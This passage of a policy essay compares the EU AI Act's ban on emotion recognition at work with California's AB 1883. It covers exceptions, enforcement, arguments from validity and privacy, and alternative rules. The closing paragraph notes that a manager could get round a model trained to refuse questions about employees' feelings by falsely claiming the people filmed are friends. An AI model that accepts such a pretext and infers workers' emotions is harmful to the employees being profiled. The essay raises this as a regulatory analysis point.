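The European ban does not cover detecting pain or fatigue, because recital 18 treats them as physical states, not emotions. An employer may therefore use software to detect a pilot's or driver's fatigue, even if the software is not very accurate. The distinction is a legal one, since pain is partly emotional.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. It takes safety to mean the protection of life and health, which rules out systems that guard against theft or fraud. It limits therapeutic use to medical devices with the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. An employer may not use emotion recognition to monitor stress in general or to detect burnout or depression, even if it wants to help.

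An employer may measure stress or lost concentration where a lapse would be dangerous, for example among people who operate heavy machinery or handle hazardous chemicals. But it must check whether a less intrusive method would work, and it may not use the data to judge performance. Member states can set stricter rules, such as forbidding medical uses of emotion recognition at work.

One of the Commission's examples fits poorly with this approach. The Commission accepts emotion recognition that assists employees or students with autism, such as a tool that helps them understand their colleagues' emotions. But an autistic worker who wants that help is more likely to open a general-purpose model on her phone than to buy a certified medical device, and the guidelines don't make clear whether the exception would apply to her.

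### Uses outside work and education

Shops, advertisers and police forces may use emotion recognition in the EU if they comply with other laws, including the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, so their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. The Act doesn't specify what emotion software's accuracy should be measured against, so a maker could declare how often its system matches observers' votes and sell it to shops that want to know what customers feel.

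These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emotion recognition and the evaluation of workers. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Some articles still give the old date, including The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026), published a month after the amendment took effect.

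The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to disclose emotion recognition, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Organisations that use it must inform the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. A shop that analyses customers' faces for emotion must tell them so, but the software's maker doesn't have to declare its accuracy under the Act until December 2027. The disclosure duty covers only systems that use biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a company that infers customers' moods from the wording of their chat messages.

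### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), sets no starting date, so under California's general rule the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids employers to use surveillance tools that use AI on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data. The act defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system.

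The original bill was much broader. The May 2026 version, which the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) summarises, would also have restricted facial recognition and stopped employers from making inferences from workers' gait or about their legally protected activities. The final act leaves employers free to use other surveillance tools, as the trade publication HR Dive noted before the governor signed it. The act also covers public employers, including cities, school districts and the University of California.

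California's act restricts the analysis of written messages more than the EU's ban does. It defines a workplace surveillance tool as one that collects, or helps to collect, employees' "data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics, or behaviors" by means other than a person's direct observation. *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the key definitions as broad. An employer that used AI to find unhappy workers from their emails or call transcripts would break the Californian law, but the EU's ban wouldn't apply.

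California's act also protects fewer groups of people. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", so it doesn't seem to cover job applicants. A company could still use AI to score candidates' enthusiasm in video interviews, which the Commission considers a breach of the European ban. AB 1883 doesn't protect students either, unless they are also employees.

The act does not define "emotional state", which matters to Nicolle Pillion and other call handlers whose employers use software to score empathy. An employer could argue that empathy is a skill, or that the software only predicts how a caller would hear the call handler. Those arguments would be strong for software that checks whether a nurse apologised for a delay, but weak for software that labels her voice cold or caring. California has no counterpart to the Commission's guidance on attitudes, so the courts or the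 state's Labor Commissioner will have to decide whether the act covers empathy scores.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the act covers customers' emotions. It applies to tools that employers use "on employees", but the emotion may be that of any "individual". Read literally, the act could prohibit software that records both sides of a call and flags angry customers, because the software collects a worker's communications and infers an individual's emotions. The more natural reading is that lawmakers meant the worker's emotions, since they put the rule in the Labor Code and wrote it to protect employees.

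Under a safety clause, the act "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety". The clause then permits tools "otherwise" if they don't do either of the forbidden things, which implies that safety tools may do them, not merely that ordinary safety cameras remain legal. An earlier version of the bill also listed safety among its exemptions.

If that reading is right, the Californian exception is much looser than the European one, because it doesn't define safety or require the employer to consider less intrusive methods. An employer might claim to monitor workers' anger to prevent violence and then use the same scores in performance reviews. The exception covers only use "to ensure safety", so using the scores in reviews should fall outside it, but someone would first have to discover that the employer was doing this.

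The exemption for defence work covers the development of aircraft for the national airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only if the employer needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, so a missile manufacturer couldn't rely on it to monitor the moods of its payroll staff.

### Enforcement

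No regulator appears to have announced a fine under the European emotion ban by early December 2026. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, enforces the ban along with several of the Act's other prohibitions (*Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*). In September 2026 it announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The inspections included telemarketing, which relies on call centres, but they covered prohibited practices in general, so they aren't evidence that any company had used emotion recognition on its staff.

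In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints under the GDPR for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer-service calls. The AI Act's emotion ban doesn't cover a call centre that analyses only its customers, but the GDPR still applies, so the call centre could face a similar case.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce AB 1883, with a penalty of up to 500 dollars for each violation. They can also ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. For a call centre with 200 workers who each take 40 calls a day, the maximum penalty would be 500 dollars if the whole system counted as one violation, 100,000 dollars if each worker counted as one, and 4 million dollars for a single day if each call did.

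Workers will probably have to rely on officials to bring cases. Amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' right to sue, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposes the bill. But one clause in the final text still names "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, so a court may have to decide whether any part of that right survived.

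Both bans also have a practical weakness, since workers may not know that software is analysing their emotions. They can see a camera but not a mood score calculated from recorded calls, and an employer that breaks the law has little reason to tell them.

### Laws that require detection

While these laws stop employers from inferring emotions, others require companies to detect distress, mostly in users of companion chatbots, which hold continuing, personal conversations. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of these chatbots to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services and to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer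 service or their own operations.

Both laws depend on what a user expresses, which a chatbot can usually find in the user's words. The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a more demanding rule in December 2025. Providers of humanlike chatbots would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Searching for mentions of suicide would not be enough, because providers would also have to judge the state of users who never mentioned how they felt.

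The EU's ban would not prevent a companion chatbot from doing this for private users. The Act's definition of emotion recognition does not cover a chatbot that analyses only typed messages. A chatbot that analysed a user's voice for distress would be high-risk and would have to disclose the analysis.

As with drowsiness warnings in cars, a false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only shows the user a crisis line's number. It would do much more harm if the operator called the police or, if an employer provided the chatbot, told a manager. An employer in California that scanned workers' messages for signs of suicide risk would be inferring their emotional state, and would have to rely on the act's undefined exception for safety.

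## Whether weak validity justifies a ban by place of use

The European and Californian laws forbid emotion inference at work even if the software is accurate. Supporters make two arguments for them. The first, about validity, is that the software doesn't reliably measure feelings, so decisions based on it are arbitrary and biased. The second, about power and privacy, is that workers and students can't refuse, and that reading their feelings harms them even when the reading is right. Campaigners often combine the two. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored AB 1883, called the tools it bans "potentially biased and invasive". But more accurate software would weaken the validity argument and, in most workplaces, strengthen the privacy argument.

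### The argument from validity

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Software can't reliably tell what people feel from their faces, voices or bodies.
2. Employers and schools will use its output to make decisions about them.
3. Decisions based on unreliable readings are arbitrary, and they discriminate if the errors fall mostly on particular groups.
4. The law should therefore ban the software in workplaces and schools.

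The claim about reliability is sound if it isn't overstated. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and author of *Atlas of AI*, wrote in *TIME* in 2021 that the 2019 review by Barrett's group had found "no reliable correlation" between facial expression and genuine emotion. The review actually found something milder, that expressions accompany feelings more often than chance would predict, but too irregularly for anyone to infer one person's feelings from her face. The claim also doesn't apply to every product. An employer could say that its software only predicts how a worker sounds to customers, and a good test might support that.

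Employers do act on such scores. *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, includes an example from the unions. The insurers MetLife and Humana used software now sold by Verint to make sure that call-centre workers sounded happy and receptive, and the software told supervisors who had needed the most prompting. The unions warned that such tools may miss cultural differences and wrongly label some speech "aggressive". This is plausible, given the evidence that people judge their own group's voices best.

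An employer could reply that supervisors also judge moods badly and no law stops them from guessing. But a worker can tell a supervisor that she has a cold, whereas software may make the same mistake about her on every call. People may also trust the software too much. Crawford and Alex Campolo call this "enchanted determinism", the belief that AI systems are beyond human understanding yet dependable enough to make life-changing predictions.

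The last step, from weak validity to a ban by place of use, is the hardest to defend, because the software is unreliable wherever it is used. A customer whose face is misread by a billboard sees the wrong advertisement, while a suspect misread by the police could lose his freedom. If errors were the reason for the ban, it would start with the police, but it covers neither use. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a bank may even use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it has safeguards and doesn't track its staff.

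According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no workplace ban and classed emotion recognition as high-risk only when used by police, migration and border authorities. The European Parliament proposed the workplace ban in 2023. Crawford noted in 2021 that a Brookings publication had suggested banning police use completely.

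The medical and safety exceptions look just as odd, since errors there can cost lives. But weak accuracy is sometimes good enough. If *p* is the chance that an alert is right, *B* the good that a correct alert does and *C* the harm that a false one does, acting on alerts is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the invented test of 1,000 call-centre moments, 15 of the 80 alerts were correct, so the alerts would do more good than harm only if a correct one did more than 4.3 times as much good as a false one did harm. Stopping a crane for two minutes because its operator seems distressed could easily meet that condition, but giving a worker a written warning for seeming angry would not.

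Validity can therefore justify the exceptions, but only if someone has measured *p* and the response to an alert is mild. The European exceptions partly address this. Medical tools need the CE mark, and safety tools must be strictly necessary, a test that software could hardly meet if it can't detect distress. California's final text has no such condition. The April 2026 version of the bill allowed safety tools only if they made no inferences about emotion, but lawmakers later dropped that condition.

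### The argument from power and privacy

This argument doesn't depend on errors:

1. Workers and students can't refuse without risking a job or a qualification.
2. Reading people's feelings without their free agreement harms them, even when the reading is right.
3. An employer's or school's interest in those feelings rarely outweighs the harm.
4. The law should therefore ban such readings at work and in education, however accurate they are.

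The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies the imbalance of power as the main reason for the European ban. It also points out that Hungary's data protection authority reasoned similarly in 2022, when it fined a bank for analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority called for a separate weighing of interests for employees because they were subordinate to the bank.

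The harm includes exposure and pressure to conform. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told Californian lawmakers that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". Emine Akar of the Institute for the Future of Work, quoted in HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work*, warns that machines "may begin to discipline us" by nudging expressions and behaviour. Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, similarly argue that people often adjust their attitudes to fit a measure that seems objective, even if it has little to do with their experience. A worker who learns to produce the tone the software rewards has changed her behaviour, whether or not the software measures emotion accurately.

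Employers can fairly defend judging what a worker expresses, since a pleasant manner is part of a service job and supervisors listened to calls long before AI. That defence doesn't entitle them to know what she feels, which is what some sellers offer. The unions quote Emotiv, which makes brain-sensing headsets, promising employers insight into "a worker's true mental and cognitive state". Affectiva, another company the committee names, advertises a "complete and nuanced understanding of human behavior, actions, and thoughts". These products are deeply intrusive if they work as claimed. Otherwise, buyers are paying for something they don't get.

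Unreliable emotion recognition software can still invade privacy because it is sometimes right. In the test of 1,000 moments, the 15 correct alerts exposed anger that the workers may have wanted to keep to themselves, and the 65 false ones attributed anger to people who weren't angry. A falsely accused worker might also have to reveal something private to clear herself, such as that she sounded flat because her father had just died.

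The table compares how well each argument justifies the choices that lawmakers made.

| Choice | Validity | Power and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Banning emotion inference at work but not in shops | Weakly, since the software is no better in shops | Mostly, since customers can usually go elsewhere |
| Leaving police and border uses out of the European ban | No, since errors there do great damage | No, since suspects and travellers can't refuse either |
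| Excepting medical and safety uses | Yes, if the tool is accurate enough for the response | Yes, if nobody reuses the data for other purposes |
| Allowing training feedback that the personnel department never sees | No, since the feedback may be wrong | Yes, since it can't affect the worker's job |
| Leaving written text out of the European ban | Partly, since words predict feelings better than tone does | No, since better predictions intrude more |

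Arguments about power and privacy explain more of these choices, but neither explains the treatment of police and border authorities. Governments probably wanted to keep the option of using emotion recognition in their own agencies.

### If the software worked

Suppose a new system found 45 of the 50 angry moments in the same test and raised only 5 false alarms. Its errors, counting false alarms and missed anger, would fall from 100 to 10, but the number of moments in which it exposed a worker's anger would rise from 15 to 45. Objections based on the old system's errors would mostly disappear, while objections based on privacy would apply to three times as many cases.

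Lydia Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* distinguishes two kinds of ethical problem. Problems of knowing too little arise when AI predicts emotions without enough information, and they may disappear as the technology improves. Problems of knowing too much arise when the technology works, because a system that accurately predicts emotions and the behaviour associated with them can be used to manipulate people. Ekman's position illustrates the second worry. He has spent his career arguing that faces reveal emotions and helped to develop early recognition technology, but according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, he now considers the technology a serious threat to privacy that needs heavy regulation.

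But accuracy would also increase the benefits. The same article reports that experts see enormous potential in health care, robotics and cars if machines learn to interpret emotions reliably. So a more accurate system strengthens the privacy case most clearly when someone other than the person being read benefits, as when a manager monitors staff. A patient who wants her doctor to notice her distress could reasonably welcome the improvement.

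Neither law exempts a company that proves its product works. That is a defect if the bans are justified by weak validity, but it is the intended result if they are justified by privacy. The California committee's analysis calls the practices "scientifically questionable" but says that whether the tools work as advertised "remains an open question".

European law may even make it harder to find out whether the software works. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A sound test would try the software on staff during real calls, and a seller that did this would risk breaching the ban. Universities have more room, because the Act also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research.

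### Other possible rules

A ban by place of use is one of several options. They differ in how they would treat a product that passes a proper test and a manager who asks a general-purpose model about an employee's emotions.

| Rule | Unproven emotion software | Software that passes a proper test | A manager who asks a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | Illegal there | Illegal there | Illegal, but hard to detect |
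| Full ban | Illegal everywhere | Illegal everywhere | Illegal, but hard to detect |
| Proof of validity before sale | Off the market | Legal, including at work | Probably outside the rule |
| Action against misleading marketing | Legal if the seller claims little | Legal | Outside the rule |
| Disclosure alone | Legal if people are told | Legal if people are told | Legal if the employee is told |
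| No special rule | Subject to general law | Subject to general law | Subject to general law |

The EU's data protection bodies came close to supporting a full ban in a 2021 joint opinion. They called inferring emotions with AI "highly undesirable" and wanted exceptions only for certain uses, such as health and research. Stark and Hoey question whether releasing such systems to the public is ever ethical while scientists disagree about what emotions are, though they don't demand a ban. They consider safeguards on use necessary but not sufficient, and want authorities to scrutinise every system that models emotion, whatever its use. Such scrutiny would deal with the inconsistency over the police. The Dutch Personal Data Authority (2025) also looks beyond the workplace, calling emotion recognition "dubious and risky" in a report whose examples include customer-service calls, smartwatches and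 chatbots. A full ban would take away a tool that some people chose, such as an autistic person who uses an app to interpret faces.

Crawford argues that AI systems, especially those that already affect people's lives, should have to pass rigorous testing before sale, as medicines and vaccines do in many countries. The FDA's rules for pain-assessment software show that a regulator can demand such evidence. But regulators would have to choose the right criterion. If they accepted observers' votes, a product could pass without anyone having checked it against people's feelings. An employer could also use an approved product on staff who had no say, so testing before sale would address the worry about validity but not the one about power.

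Many countries can act against misleading marketing without a new law. In a 2023 policy statement, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against unsupported claims about the accuracy of biometric technology. This approach would suit claims like Affectiva's, but sellers can avoid it by promising less. It mainly protects buyers, who in this case are employers, so it does little for a call-centre worker whose employer knows how unreliable her score is and uses it anyway.

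Until December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems begin, European shoppers have little more than disclosure and data protection law. California's consumer privacy law gives employees of larger companies rights to know about, correct and limit some uses of their data. Oakland Privacy argued that workers need more, since their relationship with an employer is unlike a customer's with a business. Notice lets a worker challenge a score she would otherwise never hear about, but it doesn't let her refuse to be scored. Businesses dislike notices too. When Governor Newsom vetoed a related bill in 2025, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools.

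Employers' groups mostly argued for narrower rules. A coalition including the technology trade group TechNet and the California Grocers Association told lawmakers that a blanket ban would block legitimate tools, such as those that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. It accepted that the law could limit how employers use such tools or when they may rely on them to punish someone. Most of these examples don't require inferring a feeling, since shouting and swerving can be detected from sound and movement. Local governments also feared that courts would apply the bill to security cameras and key fobs, and lawmakers narrowed it.

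Some opponents kept describing an earlier, broader version of the bill. Days after it passed, the California Farm Bureau wrote in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill severely restrained monitoring of productivity and worksite access. The final text restricts such monitoring only if the tools infer emotions or collect neural data.

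California has since adopted a version of the coalition's idea of regulating decisions. SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1883, bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data. The Farm Bureau objected to that bill too. The law reduces the damage from errors, but an employer could still monitor a worker's mood all day as long as it didn't punish her for it.

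Having no special rule is easier to defend in Europe, where the Hungarian authority stopped the bank's emotion analysis under general data protection law. The United States has fewer such laws. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says employers had been monitoring workers with "literally no rules of the road". Companies can follow voluntary guidelines, such as those Andrew McStay and Pamela Pavliscak wrote to help them "innovate ethically as well as legally". Stark and Hoey praise parts of these guidelines, but object that recognising disagreement about emotion in the abstract isn't enough if designers don't consider how it affects their products.

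### Relabelled products and general-purpose models

Any rule that depends on what software infers gives sellers a reason to describe the inference differently. Because the European ban doesn't cover merely detecting a smile or a raised voice, a seller can rename its "happy" score "smiling" and leave a manager to infer the emotion. Wolters Kluwer calls this an "escape" route for developers, and EPIC (2024), a US privacy group, raised the same concern with the Dutch regulator.

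An inspector could check whether a new name is accurate by testing whether the software detects facial movement or perceived emotion. She would need clips of polite smiles that observers don't rate as happy, and clips of people who barely move their lips but whom observers do rate as happy. A real smile detector would respond to the polite smiles but not to the other clips. Software trained on observers' ratings of happiness would tend to do the reverse. The developer's training labels would also be evidence.

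This test wouldn't detect a seller that had actually replaced its emotion model with a smile counter. The manager would then infer how workers felt from less information than the old software had. In the invented example, the worker whose job required smiling was happy in only 29 per cent of the calls in which she smiled, so a manager who ranked staff by smiles would make many mistakes even if the count were accurate. She would also be under the same pressure to smile. The new arrangement is therefore no better than the old one on either argument for the ban. The regulator would also have to prove what the manager did with the numbers, perhaps from performance reviews and emails, because the software wouldn't show it.

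Emotion inference can also be a minor feature of another product. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions, and finds it unclear whether the European ban covers it. If secondary features were exempt, sellers would have another way around the law.

The first version of California's AB 1883 prohibited tools that incorporated "emotion recognition technology", according to a California Legislature analysis from March 2026. In April, lawmakers amended the bill to prohibit inferring emotional states instead. A company could argue that a transcription tool or a general-purpose model isn't emotion recognition technology, but it would find it harder to deny that a manager who asked such a model which employees seemed unhappy had used it to infer emotions.

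The other rules are harder to apply to general-purpose models. If a manager uploads a recorded meeting and asks who seems discouraged, there may be no emotion product for a regulator to certify and no advertisement to correct. A ban on the use would still apply, but the only evidence may be the manager's chat history, which the employees would have no reason to request. Developers could train models to refuse questions about employees' feelings, but the manager could claim that the people in the video were friends. This lie would be less useful with a model that described only what it could see and hear, because its answer wouldn't depend on who the manager said they were.
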